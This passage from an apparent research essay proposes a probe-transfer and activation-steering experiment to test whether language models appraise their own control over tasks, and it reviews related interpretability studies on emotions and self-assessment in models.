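Zare's requirements for emotional character go further. Zare distinguishes three levels and places current language models at Level 1, where emotion concepts influence behaviour. Level 2 adds stakes, and Level 3 adds a continuous history and a lasting model of oneself, so that the system could become braver or more resentful through what happens to it. A saved log of past conversations would not be enough, because the events would have to change how the system evaluates new ones. Appraisal requires less, since a person with severe amnesia can still judge that an approaching car is dangerous.

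### A transfer test

To test whether a model judges its own situation or only knows how people judge theirs, researchers could train appraisal probes on descriptions of people, apply them without retraining while the model does its own task, and then steer the model along the same directions. Control would be a good dimension to start with, because the studies of models' own tasks did not separate it from failure.

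The researchers would first train a control probe on stories about people dealing with problems, keeping the emotion constant to prevent label leakage. A probe trained on stories might fail on a mathematics transcript only because the format is unfamiliar. They would therefore check that the probe also works on a story about Anna, a student stuck on a mathematics problem.

Next, the model would attempt some problems itself. The researchers would keep the ones it got wrong and give it the same feedback each time. They would also have it retry each problem from scratch repeatedly to measure how often it succeeds. If the probe detects how much control the model has, its readings should be higher for problems the model usually solves. But the probe might only be detecting which problems look hard, so the researchers should also present the same work as Anna's and vary how skilled the story says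 she is. The readings should then follow Anna's skill when the work is presented as hers and the model's success rate when it is presented as the model's own.

For the steering experiment, each run would begin with Anna's story and continue with the model's own problem. The researchers would raise or lower control only on the tokens where the model reasons about its own problem, then stop steering and continue the run in separate copies. In one copy, the model decides whether to try again, which gives

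persistence = P(try again) / (P(try again) + P(stop))

where P is the probability of each reply. In another copy it rates Anna's control, and in another it states whether its last answer was correct. Suppose lowering control reduces persistence from 0.7 to 0.4, while Anna's rating stays at 3 out of 5 and the model still recognises that its answer was wrong. The steering would then have changed something specific to the model's own prospects.

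The question about correctness is needed because a model may also stop trying if it comes to believe it has succeeded. "Persistence" here can mean sticking with the current approach, which high-value steering made Qwen3-8B do, or making another attempt after a failure.

| Does the probe track the model's own control? | What steering changes | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Persistence, but not the rating of Anna | The model judges its own control separately and acts on the judgement |
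| Yes | Persistence and the rating of Anna | One representation of control affects both, with no sign that the model keeps its own apart |
| Yes | Only the rating of Anna | The information about its own control is present, but this direction does not affect its persistence |
| Yes | Neither | The model does not use the direction, or the probe's weights are poor for steering |
| No | Persistence | The steering affects persistence by another route, such as tone or confidence |
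| No | Not persistence | Knowledge about people does not carry over, though the model may represent its own control along another direction |

The researchers should also steer the tokens of Anna's story. If this changed her rating but not the model's persistence, the case that the model judges its own situation separately from Anna's would be much stronger. This result would still not refute the role-play objection, because a model playing the assistant also has to keep the assistant's prospects separate from Anna's.

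### The closest studies

No published study appears to have run the whole test. Sofroniew and colleagues came closest. They applied vectors derived from stories to tasks Claude itself was failing, then steered Claude with those vectors. But the vectors represented emotions rather than appraisals, and they did not report whether the same steering changed how Claude read other people.

*Don't Ask* (2026) also transfers probes between settings. It trains them on single replies that models wrote under instruction, for concepts such as wellbeing and focus, and applies them to ten-turn conversations. To check the probes, the researchers had the models rewrite some of the replies in those conversations, for example "in the happiest way possible", and removed the instruction before applying the probe. Scores moved in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the change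 was statistically significant in 31. The transfer test needs a similar check, although its probes were trained on descriptions of people and these were trained on the models' own replies.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) predicts how well models will perform from their self-assessments on scales from appraisal theory, including anticipated effort, goal relevance and pleasantness. Researchers could compare these ratings with appraisal probe readings, but a match might only show that the model describes itself using what it knows about people.

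*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) already contains a suitable measure of persistence. The researchers told models that their answers to 100 mathematics problems were wrong, then compared the probability of replies that stop with that of replies that try again. Another task suggests that models may distinguish between negative beliefs about themselves. Training on replies that expressed a belief in being incapable had a larger effect on how readily models chose "I don't know" than training on replies that expressed a belief in being worthless. The wording of the replies can't easily explain this, because "I don't know" appeared in only four of the replies about being incapable and five of those about being worthless. Both beliefs are unpleasant, but being incapable relates more directly to coping potential.
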